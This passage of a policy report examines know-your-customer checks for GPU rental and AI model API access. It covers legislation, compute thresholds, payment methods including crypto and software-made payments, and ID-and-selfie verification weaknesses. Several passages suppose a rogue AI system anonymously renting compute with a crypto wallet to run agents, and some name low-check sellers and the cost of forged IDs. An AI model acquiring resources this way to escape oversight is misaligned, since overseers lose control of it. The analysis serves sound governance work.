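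The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks legislation. It then went to the Senate's banking committee, and in mid-November ABC News still reported that only the House had passed it. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

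A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of sellers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS. Voluntary reporting might help a careful company that worries about the legal risk of sharing customer information, but it does nothing about a seller that prefers not to know about misuse.

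In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a very large model, ask about the customer's purpose, and keep the ability to shut off the customer's computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, regulates the developers of large models but places no such duty on the companies that rent them chips.

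The EU's AI Act also regulates developers and deployers. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and it gives developers of such models extra duties. It doesn't require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Britain has no general AI statute, and its money-laundering regulations apply to banks, casinos, estate agents and some other businesses, but not to cloud companies.

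Chinese law is stricter about names. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to obtain a user's real identity before providing internet access, domain names or messaging, and the large Chinese cloud companies verify customers' names before selling to them. This check, which banks call identity verification, can prevent anonymous accounts, but it is not designed to find a hidden owner or limit how much a named customer can run.

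American law now requires some sellers to look for only one of the four buyers who might want inference, the barred company, and only if it is large and rents abroad. No American rule in force requires a seller to ask an anonymous individual for a name before renting out a machine. The same is true for a criminal group or a rogue AI system, unless the seller has some reason to suspect that it is on a sanctions list. In practice, the checks these buyers face depend on each rental company's policy.

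### Why a training threshold misses inference

If Congress or the Commerce Department revived the older proposals, they would still have to change what the seller counts. Training a model is one long job that ends in one product, so it makes sense to add up the operations and compare the total with a threshold. Inference has no such end point. A buyer can do harm with the first day's output, and the running total is a poor measure of that harm.

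Suppose, though, that a seller did count inference towards a training threshold. One thousand H100s, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of it, perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year:

*1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25*

That is an eighth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. The customer could run 1,000 chips continuously for almost eight years before crossing it. At $3 per chip-hour, the rent would cost more than $200 million. The table shows the same calculation for the three purchases considered earlier.

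| H100s rented | Operations in a year | Time to reach GPT-4's training total (2 × 10^25) | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 × 10^23 | about 200 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2 months | 9 to 10 months |

Even these times are too short, because 40 percent is typical of training, and inference often runs at a far lower rate. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, needs about 10^11 operations per token. In Lambda's test, a machine with eight B200s processed about 4,560 tokens a second, counting both input and output. The whole machine therefore performed roughly 4.5 × 10^14 operations a second, about as many as a single H100 at 40 percent. At that rate, 1,000 B200s would take more than fifty years to reach 10^26 operations.

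A seller that multiplied chip-hours by a fixed 40 percent would get a higher count and catch the customer sooner. But the choice of assumption changes the result more than tenfold in this example, which is a good reason not to use total operations for inference.

Egan and Heim wrote their scheme for the development of AI systems. They explicitly set inference aside and mentioned oversight of it as a possible later policy. This was reasonable in 2023, when a few developers controlled the best models and the main worry was who would train the next one. It is less reasonable now that anyone can download a model close to the best and rent a machine to run it.

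The amount of capacity a customer holds at one time is a better measure for inference, and the November 2026 rule uses it. The Bureau says it chose a level of computing power suitable for training or running advanced models. A customer with 760 H100s reaches that level on the first day, while the same chips at 40 percent utilization would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

If lawmakers applied that threshold to every customer instead of only those from embargoed countries, sellers would have to identify anyone who rented 1,000 chips, which is about the scale at which nearly every buyer has to rent. Sellers would still not have to identify someone running a few hundred agents on a single machine. To cover that person, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to eight chips, and sellers would also have to check thousands of ordinary software firms.

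### Adding up one customer's chips across sellers

Customers who want to avoid being reported can keep their purchases just below a reporting threshold. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits across days or banks to stay under that amount. This is called structuring, and it is a crime in the US. Egan and Heim expected some computing customers to do the same by breaking large projects into pieces that each fall below the threshold. They wanted sellers to detect a single customer posing as several, and to share information about customers who divide their purchases.

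One response, which researchers considered in 2026, is to audit how much computing power each seller has provided to each customer. An auditor would calculate each customer's total from the seller's logs and invoices, using the formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

The auditor could also check the seller. A company with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month. If its invoices account for 600,000, the other 120,000 went unused or went to someone who isn't in the books, and electricity records would help show which.

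Auditing sellers one at a time would miss a purchase split among several of them, even if every seller kept accurate records. If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of ten companies, they would have 7,000, but each audit would show only 700. Only someone who combined the ten companies' records would see the total.

Pooling is difficult partly because antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. The sellers could instead send their totals to a government office or an independent auditor, so that no company would see a rival's customer list. The office or auditor would add up the totals and contact a seller only when a customer's combined total exceeded the threshold.

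The records would also need a common identifier for each customer, such as a tax number or the identity of a beneficial owner. If a buyer uses a different company at every seller, the total will be wrong unless someone has already connected the companies. An audit can therefore add up a known customer's chips, but it can't identify the customer. It also can't include sellers in countries that don't take part, and a buyer may need only one large seller in such a country.

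### Cost, privacy and enforcement

American business groups opposed the customer identification program when it was proposed. In its comments on the proposed rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 itself. It called know-your-customer requirements expensive, hard on small firms and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale, and preferred that the government promote good security practice. The i2Coalition, a trade body for hosting and cloud companies, also filed comments against the rule.

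Banks' experience gives some support to the complaint about cost. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on compliance against financial crime in 2022. They answer that a scheme for computing would be much smaller, because it would apply only to a handful of sellers, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to the few customers who can afford to train a leading model. A customer about to spend $50 million on chips can easily supply its articles of association, and already has most of the documents ready for its bank.

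This is a good answer for training, but it weakens as the threshold falls. If a thorough check of a company and its owners costs the seller $1,000, that equals about sixteen minutes' rent for a customer with 760 H200s, but nearly twice the whole bill for someone who rents an eight-chip machine for a day at $3 per chip-hour. The Chamber's objection is strongest against a rule like the 2024 proposal, which had no minimum size and would have applied to a hosting company whose typical customer pays a few dollars a month. It is much weaker against a capacity threshold of several hundred chips.

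The privacy objection depends less on size, because the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's complaint that customer checks conflict with privacy law applies to any scheme that collects personal data across borders. Egan and Heim reply that the seller already knows how much computing each customer uses and wouldn't need to look at code or data. They consider this limit on what the seller examines important because cloud companies sell privacy as a feature, and some offer "confidential" computing that prevents even the seller from seeing a customer's code or data.

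That reply addresses information about customers' activity, but not about their identities. The home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of a company's owners are sensitive, and a seller who collects them has to protect them from theft. A high threshold helps here too, because sellers then keep files on few people. The 2024 proposal would have created far more of these files, and sellers would have had to ask Americans some questions just to establish that the rule didn't apply to them.

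Another worry is that strict American sellers would lose customers to lax foreign ones. Egan and Heim shared this worry enough to oppose a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which they thought would reduce US market share and push China to build its own capacity. They preferred supervised renting to selling the hardware, since a cloud company can cut off a customer but nobody can recall an exported chip. Heim and colleagues concluded that many countries would need to adopt oversight, or AI work would move to wherever the rules are weakest. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem by covering American chips abroad. The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips, but it has no such leverage over data centres that use Huawei chips.

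A law doesn't by itself make every seller comply. American banks were required to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but few did so before regulators began enforcing the rule in 1985. That year the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported, Egan and Heim recount. FinCEN, which now enforces these rules on banks, had a budget of $229 million for 2024, including money for 350 staff. The Commerce Department would need to build similar enforcement capacity before a small rental company had much reason to fear being caught.

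## Payment checks and sign-up practice in GPU rental

No general law governs what GPU rental companies must ask customers before giving them access, so each company sets its own requirements. These vary widely, as the companies' instructions to new customers show.

### Four sellers compared

To open an AWS account in May 2026, a customer gave an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, then entered a code that AWS sent to their phone. The published steps were the same for personal and business accounts. Activation usually took minutes.

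AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, the August 2026 guide for its European cloud, lists a default quota of zero for machines with its large Nvidia chips, so a customer with a new account must request an increase before renting one. AWS counts these quotas in virtual processors, and one machine with eight B200s uses 192, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* (March 2026). The request includes a description of the intended use and covers only one region. As of July 2026, AWS support could approve, partly approve or deny it, and an increase could take a couple of days. SkyPilot's *Requesting Quota Increase* (July 2026), a guide from an open-source project for running jobs on many clouds, advises customers to answer the support team's emails about how they will use the chips.

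Lambda, the specialist AI cloud, relies more on card checks. Its *Managing billing* (August 2026) describes a $10 test charge and lists reasons purchases fail. Lambda refuses debit and prepaid cards, treats purchases through a VPN (a service that hides the customer's internet address) as suspicious, and accepts purchases only from certain countries, which do not include China.

Vast.ai runs a marketplace where machine owners set their own prices. Customers verify an email address and buy credit in advance. According to its *Billing* page (June 2026), they can pay by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com. A customer who leaves the invoice details blank gets an invoice made out to an email address.

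Akash Network is a decentralised network whose independent providers bid to host each job. In July 2026, it offered a $1 trial to anyone with an email address, but only on chips up to the RTX 3090, a gaming card. Customers who added a payment card could use any chip on the network, including H200s and B200s. They could also bypass the managed website and pay from their own cryptocurrency wallet. By August, Akash Network's *Getting Started* listed a credit card as a requirement for the trial, "for identity verification only". Either the policy had changed or Akash's pages were inconsistent.

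| Seller | When | Contact details | Payment | Needed to rent large chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | March–August 2026 | Email, phone, billing address | Verified payment method | Approved quota increase |
| Lambda | August 2026 | Billing address in a supported country | Major credit card | Card that passes a $10 test charge |
| Vast.ai | June 2026 | Email | Prepaid, by card or cryptocurrency | Credit in the account |
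| Akash Network, website | July 2026 | Email, Google or GitHub account | Card | Card on file |
| Akash Network, own wallet | July 2026 | Wallet address | Cryptocurrency | Money in the wallet |

None of these routine sign-ups involves a search for a company's beneficial owner. AWS's review comes closest to a real conversation with the customer, but it tests whether the customer's own description of the intended use is plausible.

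### How much a new customer gets

Starting quotas vary even among companies of the same type. Google Cloud put a global GPU quota on new accounts in August 2026, and its list of quota types has no standard one for H200s or B200s, only quotas for customers who commit to a purchase or accept that Google may interrupt their jobs. In the forum post *GPU Quota increase beyond 0* (seen in March 2026), the user miend described automatic refusals despite a long billing history. According to miend, Google's sales staff said they couldn't help because the project was personal and didn't belong to an organisation. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that individuals may find it harder than companies to rent GPUs from Google.

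Nebius, a specialist cloud, gave new users far higher limits. According to an announcement online in September 2025, every new user could immediately start sixteen H100s and eight H200s, enough to run two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By May 2026, Nebius had default and full quota tiers and moved customers between them automatically.

Some sellers cap spending instead of the number of chips. In May 2026, Runpod's default limit was $80 an hour, which pays for sixteen H200s at $4.80 per chip-hour, enough to run two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That month, Fireworks AI allowed customers without a payment method no chips for training jobs, and those with a payment method 32 each of the H200, B200 and B300. Fireworks manages those jobs, so customers can't use the 96 chips as freely as rented machines.

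Other specialist clouds rent their best chips only through their sales teams. According to Desai's *GPU Quota vs Capacity*, in July 2026 Crusoe required buyers to negotiate a fixed-term contract with its sales team for several kinds of chip, including the H100 SXM, B200 and B300. CoreWeave invited customers, through its sales team, only after approving their organisation. A salesperson who negotiates a contract probably learns more about a buyer than a sign-up form would reveal. But the seller mostly wants to know whether the buyer can pay for the whole term, so a well-funded subsidiary of a barred company could still pass.

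### What a payment proves

A payment proves that the person placing the order could use some source of money. It is evidence of identity only if an institution has identified the owner of that money and the owner is the one placing the order. Even then, the seller may not know the name the institution has on record.

| Method | Who has identified the payer | What the seller learns | Can the payer reverse it? | Does it link accounts? |
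|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The bank that issued the card | Whether the card works and the details match | Yes, through a dispute | Yes, if the buyer reuses the card |
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank | Usually the account holder's name | Rarely for a wire; more easily for a direct debit | Yes, if the buyer reuses the account |
| Prepaid credit | Whoever identified the original source of money, if anyone | The balance and where the credit came from | Depends on the original payment | Only through the original payment or a transfer record |
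| Cryptocurrency | Possibly an exchange or payment processor, possibly nobody | The amount and perhaps a wallet address | No | Only if the buyer reuses an address or someone traces the money |

When a buyer provides a card, the seller's payment processor asks the issuing bank to approve a small charge. In September 2025, AWS held the amount for three to five days and required the billing address to match the bank's record. Google Cloud told customers in August 2026 that their name had to match too. The bank can also ask its customer for a code or a fingerprint. AWS's *Managing your payment verifications* (August 2026) explains that the bank sends codes only to the card's registered owner. Someone who has stolen a card number and an address might pass the address check but would probably be unable to provide the code or fingerprint.

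Cardholders can usually dispute a charge for several months. A seller who accepts a stolen card may therefore lose the money long after the customer has used the GPUs, so sellers that take cards invest in fraud screening. Stripe reports that Runpod uses Stripe's fraud tools, including automatic fingerprinting, to combat disputed charges and repeated use of promotional offers. Such tools can detect one card used for several accounts, but they have more trouble with a person who holds several cards, and some banks issue extra "virtual" card numbers on request. DigitalOcean refused virtual and prepaid cards in July 2026. In January 2025, Genesis Cloud checked that customers did not use the same phone number for many accounts.

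A bank transfer is better evidence of a buyer's identity than a card payment, because the bank has had to identify the account holder and the seller normally sees the name. But sellers tend to offer bank transfers only to large customers, so smaller customers, whom sellers know least about, pay by card. In July 2026, Google Cloud offered monthly invoicing only to businesses that had been registered for at least a year and expected to spend $40,000 a year. That amount would rent one eight-H200 machine for about 43 days at $4.80 per chip-hour.

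With prepaid credit, the person who pays may not be the person who uses the GPUs. On Vast.ai, one customer can send credit to another with only the recipient's email address, according to its *Billing* page. The recipient can then rent GPUs with money from someone else's card. Vast.ai has a record of the transfer that an investigator could follow, but the card check identified only the sender.

Cryptocurrency payments give the seller the least information about the buyer's identity. A wallet is essentially a secret key that controls money on a public ledger, and anyone can create one without applying to a bank. The ledger permanently records every payment, but it lists addresses instead of names. If the seller uses a payment processor, the processor may check the buyer's identity. In November 2025, Runpod advised customers to open a Crypto.com account and complete any identity checks in advance.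 In that case, Crypto.com knows who the customer is, even if Runpod never sees the documents.

In May 2026, new customers of Latitude.sh, which rents out whole servers, could add a card and then either upload a government identity document or buy $100 of credit, which they could pay for in cryptocurrency. Hourly plans then started with a $100 spending limit. Buying credit doesn't establish who the customer is, though the $100 price probably deters people who open accounts in bulk to cause trouble.

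### Billing afterwards and billing in advance

A seller that bills after use is extending credit to its customers. As of July 2026, AWS charged monthly, or more often if it suspected that an account was fraudulent or might not pay. At the late-November market price of $9.52 per chip-hour, a machine with eight B200s would cost about $55,000 to rent for 30 days. Lambda invoices weekly, so it would risk about $12,800 on the same machine. For 1,000 B200s, a month's unpaid bill would be almost $7 million.

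Sellers in this position have a commercial reason to check their customers, whatever the law requires. AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* (seen in May 2024) lists "to minimize billing risks for new customers" as one purpose of AWS's quotas. Quotas that rise with use work like a bank's credit limit, because a customer who has paid several small bills is more likely to pay a large one.

Prepayment removes the need to check customers' identities to make sure they pay their bills. Vast.ai updates balances every few seconds and stops a machine automatically when the money runs out, so it can lose little more than some storage fees. A seller still has to worry about later disputes over card payments, but not over cryptocurrency payments, where a false name costs it nothing. Even when payment is secure, a seller may screen customers to obey sanctions law, protect its reputation or stop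 people from collecting free trial credit.

DigitalOcean's payment rules fit this explanation. In July 2026, it turned away prepaid cards but accepted stablecoins from more than 400 kinds of wallet. Stablecoins are cryptocurrency tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. DigitalOcean offered stablecoin payment only to some customers and in some places. These rules make more sense as a way to ensure that payments are final than as a way to identify customers, since a stablecoin wallet can hide its owner at least as well as a prepaid card.

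### Payments made by software

A program that holds a wallet's key can pay without a person present. It signs a transfer order, and the network checks the signature and the balance. Akash Network recommends its command-line tool for automation, and that tool works with the customer's own wallet, so a program can already rent chips this way.

Several companies launched systems in 2025 to make such payments routine. In x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced that May, a program requests something from a server, and the server replies with a price and a payment address. The program signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server, or a payment service working for it, verifies the payment and delivers. The basic protocol requires the buyer to control a funded wallet but not to identify its owner. A payment service can screen addresses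 against sanctions lists, and a seller can add an identity check, but neither is required.

Payment systems built around cards and human shoppers require more from the buyer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses signed "mandates" to show that a user authorised a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from April 2025, gives registered software agents tokens linked to a cardholder's account. A bank has identified that cardholder, who can dispute a purchase. If GPU sellers accepted only these systems, software could still rent GPUs, but an identified person would be behind each payment. Sellers that accept x402 or plain wallet transfers don't have that assurance.

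### Exchanges, issuers and frozen money

Most people get cryptocurrency from an exchange, and exchanges in the United States and the EU must identify their customers. An individual who pays a GPU seller anonymously with stablecoins bought at a regulated exchange has therefore given the exchange their name. Police can trace the payment back along the ledger and ask the exchange for the name. The seller can't get the name this way, and it doesn't know whether the customer used an exchange, since people can also earn cryptocurrency, trade for it privately or steal it.

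Stablecoin issuers do even less to make up for missing identity checks. Tether and Circle, the two largest, identify customers who buy or redeem tokens directly with them, but the tokens can then pass between wallets whose owners the issuer has never identified. The GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, applies anti-money-laundering rules to American issuers and requires them to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order, but it doesn't require them to identify every holder.

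Stablecoin issuers do freeze funds, but usually only a small share of what they have issued. The analytics firm AMLBot counted 7,268 addresses that Tether froze between 2023 and 2025, or six or seven a day, holding about $3.3 billion. It counted 372 for Circle, holding $109 million. Tether's three-year total is less than 2 percent of the more than $180 billion of its main token in circulation at the end of 2025.

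The issuer also has to freeze the tokens before the buyer spends them. Issuers mostly act on reports of theft, fraud or sanctions violations, and renting a GPU doesn't give anyone a reason to file one. Once the buyer has exchanged the tokens for credit, the seller or its processor owns them, and freezing the buyer's empty wallet doesn't stop the rented machine. A freeze is a more serious threat to a buyer who keeps a large balance to pay for months of rental.

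### A buyer who prepays in cryptocurrency

Payment checks work reasonably well where the seller extends credit, but they fail when a buyer already has cryptocurrency and chooses a seller that asks for little else. Sellers could reasonably argue that these checks are enough, because most customers pay by card or through a bank, large customers sign contracts, and criminals would have difficulty finding clean money.

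In June 2026, Spheron asked for a verified email address and accepted cryptocurrency deposits of $50 to $5,000. At $4.80 per chip-hour, $5,000 rents a machine with eight H200s for more than five days. The payment processor might identify the buyer, but if it doesn't, probably nobody will. An anonymous individual, a criminal group or a rogue AI system with a funded wallet could rent enough computing power this way to run one copy of a large model, so the second premise fails at this scale.

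The protection holds up better at 1,000 chips, mainly because supply is limited. Crusoe and CoreWeave want a contract for that many, and AWS would review the request. A buyer could try to rent 125 separate machines through marketplaces, since copies of a finished model don't have to be connected, but that many would have to be free at once. As Crusoe's Desai points out, permission to rent chips doesn't help when none are available. The buyer would also have to spend about $115,200 a day in cryptocurrency and get past each seller's spending limits. The protection would weaken if sellers with light checks on buyers grew, or if a glut of chips left more machines idle.

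Sellers could tighten their controls without collecting passports from everyone. Latitude.sh requires a valid card even from customers who then pay in cryptocurrency, so it can still rely on a bank's identity check. A low spending limit for new accounts that pay only in cryptocurrency would also slow down a large buyer. Both measures burden honest customers, some of whom use cryptocurrency because they can't get a credit card or live in a country that card-only sellers don't serve.

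## Identity verification for model API customers

Few GPU rental companies ask individual customers for a passport. Since 2025, the companies that sell access to the best closed models have begun asking some customers to verify their identity, usually by photographing an identity document and then their own face. The third premise is that a check ties an account to a real person or firm. Checking a document and a face is the most direct way to do this for a person, but even a check that works perfectly leaves much unknown about who will use the account.

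### How a document-and-selfie check works

AI companies usually hire a specialist to check customers' identities. Anthropic uses Persona Identities, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The customer needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. It has said the check typically takes under five minutes, as reported in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*.

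A full check of this type has five parts, though sellers often leave some out:

1. Document authenticity. Software works out which country issued the document and compares its fonts, layout and visible security features with the official design. It also compares the machine-readable lines on a passport with the printed details. Those lines contain check digits, which catch misreadings but not forgers, because anyone can calculate them.
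2. Live presence. The customer takes a selfie or a short video, and software judges whether a living person is in front of the camera. An attacker might hold up a photograph or wear a mask, which specialists call a presentation attack. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds artificial video to the software in place of the camera's.
3. Face match. A neural network turns the selfie and the document's portrait into two lists of numbers, and the software calculates how similar they are. The customer passes if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold turns away more impostors but also more genuine owners.
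4. Record lookup. The provider compares the name, birth date and document number with government or commercial records, if it has access to any.
5. Later re-checking. The seller asks for a new selfie or document when, for example, the old document expires or the account starts behaving differently.

Each part is useful against some frauds and useless against others.

| What the buyer presents | Document authenticity | Live presence and face match | Record lookup |
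|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen genuine document | No help | Should catch it | Helps only if the owner reported the theft |
| A forged document with the buyer's own photograph | Should catch it | No help | Catches invented details, where records exist |
| A forged document with a computer-generated face | Should catch it | Live presence should catch it | Catches invented details, where records exist |
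| A genuine document whose owner takes the selfie on the buyer's behalf | No help | No help | No help |

A buyer who puts their own photograph on a forged document passes the face match because the face on the document is theirs. To catch the fraud, the seller has to spot the forgery or notice that no matching record exists.

Passing an identity check shows that someone who resembled the photo on an apparently genuine document held it at the time, but not who will use the account later or what for. The customer can give the login to someone else, or put the API key into a program that thousands of people use. The check also doesn't show how many accounts the person has. A seller can search its own records for the same face or document number, but a person with a passport and a driving licence has two numbers, and the seller can't search its competitors' records.

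### Forged documents and synthetic faces

Even trained people find it hard to match a face to a photograph. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. Software is now far better. In NIST's continuing tests on good-quality photographs, the leading algorithms reject well under 1 percent of pairs that show the same person when set to accept about one impostor in a million.

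The other parts of the check are weaker. For *FantasyID* (2025), Korshunov and colleagues printed cards that imitate identity documents, photographed them with three devices, and made forgeries by altering the images with AI tools. Four leading forgery detectors, each set to reject about 10 percent of genuine cards, missed close to half of the forgeries. These were research programs built for images in general, and a commercial product designed to check specific documents, such as Dutch passports, may do better. But NIST's identity guidelines, revised in 2025, still allow document-checking software to accept up to 10 percent of forgeries and reject up to 10 percent of genuine documents.

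Adding a human reviewer would probably not help much with synthetic faces. In Nightingale and Farid (2022), 315 people classified faces as real or computer-generated with 48 percent accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. A separate group that received training and feedback reached 59 percent. In 2023, NIST tested 82 programs for detecting presentation attacks, such as masks and photographs held up to the camera. Results varied widely with the type of attack, and only a small share of developers had programs that could reliably detect certain types.

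These tests all predate the current image and video generators. Error rates for synthetic material are probably higher now, unless detectors have improved as quickly.

Forgeries are also cheap. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that it had passed the identity check of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with a fake document image from a website that charged $15. One success gives no error rate, but the price allows a rough calculation:

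*Expected cost per account = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that it passes*

If each attempt to pass the identity check with a forged ID costs $15, an account costs about $150 on average when 10 percent of attempts succeed and $30 when half do. A buyer who wants as many Claude tokens as one rented machine can produce pays about $5,700 a day, so the forgery adds little to the total cost. This calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught, which may matter more than the price, because account screening detects patterns such as ten failed attempts from one device.

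Identity checks also reject honest customers. Fatima and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One product treated demographic groups evenly but rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, plus or minus 4.5 points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants.

Anthropic lets customers attempt identity verification several times, which helps both honest customers and forgers. Suppose each attempt wrongly rejects 10 percent of genuine customers and accepts 10 percent of forgeries, and that attempts are independent. After three tries, only 0.1 percent of genuine customers are still locked out, but 27 percent of forgers have been accepted. Real attempts aren't independent, because a worn licence or a badly lit face may fail every time, so the benefit to honest customers is smaller than this.

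### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI check

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to require an identity document and selfie from every model API customer. Anthropic added limited identity verification in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. It may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. By August, it had a separate procedure for organisations, in which it asked for a legal name, address and registration number, and a photo ID from the person completing the verification. These requirements don't include the owners' names, so a shell company might meet them.

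On 8 July, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect identity documents, selfies and facial geometry templates (numerical descriptions of a face). The change covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, not the developer platform through which Anthropic sells its model API, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Company spokesperson Michael Aciman said that even among consumers, Anthropic would request identification only from a small group whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, to give them a way to appeal instead of suspending them outright, as reported in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

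OpenAI started earlier, with its API customers. According to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025), it introduced a "Verified Organisation" status in April 2025 that would unlock its most advanced models. One person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. By August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limited each person to verifying one account or organisation in total, and warned that further attempts may lead to blocked access. This makes it harder for one person to obtain several verified accounts, but it is awkward for a freelancer who manages accounts for two clients. Customers who fail verification keep whatever access they already had.

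OpenAI is much stricter about hacking. Its Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for finding and testing vulnerabilities, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. OpenAI considers the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, as well as their identity.

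Individuals must also be adults, have a paid plan and register a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login secret that can't be copied off it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those who don't comply go back to standard access. The key doesn't guarantee who will use the account later, because the owner can lend it and can keep other passkeys for signing in. OpenAI requires people who lose access because of their security settings to verify their identity again.

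According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds exploitable vulnerabilities and develops fixes. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it launched on 5 November 2026 for a small number of approved customers. An organisation needs separate approval for the model and must connect from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed in advance.

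Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models in a similar way. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In November, it announced Mythos 5.2 and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

In June 2026, President Trump issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, days after their release. Fable was still unavailable two weeks later, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans if it had known every user's nationality. Verifying account holders wouldn't have been enough,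 because an American company with an account may have foreign employees.

### What mistakes cost under each approach

A seller can check everyone, only accounts that look suspicious, or only people who want a restricted capability. The same software makes very different mistakes in the three cases. The table shows a hypothetical seller with a million customers, of whom 1,000 mean harm and carry forged documents. The check accepts 10 percent of forgeries and rejects 10 percent of honest customers, the limits in NIST's guidelines. Nobody gets a second try. In the second case, account screening flags half of the harmful customers and 1 percent of the honest ones. In the third, all 1,000 harmful customers and 20,000 honest ones apply for the restricted capability.

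| Who takes the check | Identity files collected | Honest customers refused | What they lose | Harmful customers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 99,900 | The account | 100 |
| Flagged accounts | 10,490 | 999 | The account | 550 |
| Applicants for a restricted capability | 21,000 | 2,000 | The extra capability | 100 with the capability, 1,000 with ordinary access |

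All the inputs except the two error rates are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the values chosen. Checking everyone stops the largest number of harmful customers, but it also turns away about a hundred times as many honest customers as checking only flagged accounts. The seller would have to offer retries and human review on a large scale, and would lose some of the benefit because forgers could retry too.

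When a provider checks identity only for flagged accounts, most of the errors come from the screening that flags them. Harmful customers who look ordinary never have to show a document. For honest customers who are flagged, the check is a burden unless they would otherwise have lost the account, in which case a passport scan gives them a chance to keep it. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, so it flags many people by mistake.

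When a check only unlocks a capability, a wrongly rejected customer can carry on with ordinary work, though a security researcher may still lose a lot. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

Unlocking also does the least to limit how much a buyer can use. A fraudster who needs millions of persuasive letters, or a rogue AI system that wants ordinary inference to run agents, has no use for a hacking model and so never has to apply for one. The third premise fails for these buyers because the seller may not check them at all. It is much stronger for a buyer who needs Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber, because the seller investigates the applicant as well as the identity document.

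### Where authenticated accounts fall short

In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, puts identity checks in the wider context of twenty ways to govern AI at the point of inference, and rates how close each one is to use. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring evidence is true, and seven enforce limits.

| Readiness | Meaning | Number |
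|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying commercial technology | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept exists | 1 |

The ratings rely on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of AWS. A second person rated seven of the twenty independently, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

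The authenticated account is one of the fifteen deployable mechanisms. Under Ansari's definition, the seller verifies each API customer's identity, keeps request logs that it can link to that identity, and lets regulators or auditors see the logs under a set procedure. All four companies have technology for this, which is enough for a "deployable" rating. The rating means that the parts are available, but they may not form a complete or secure system.

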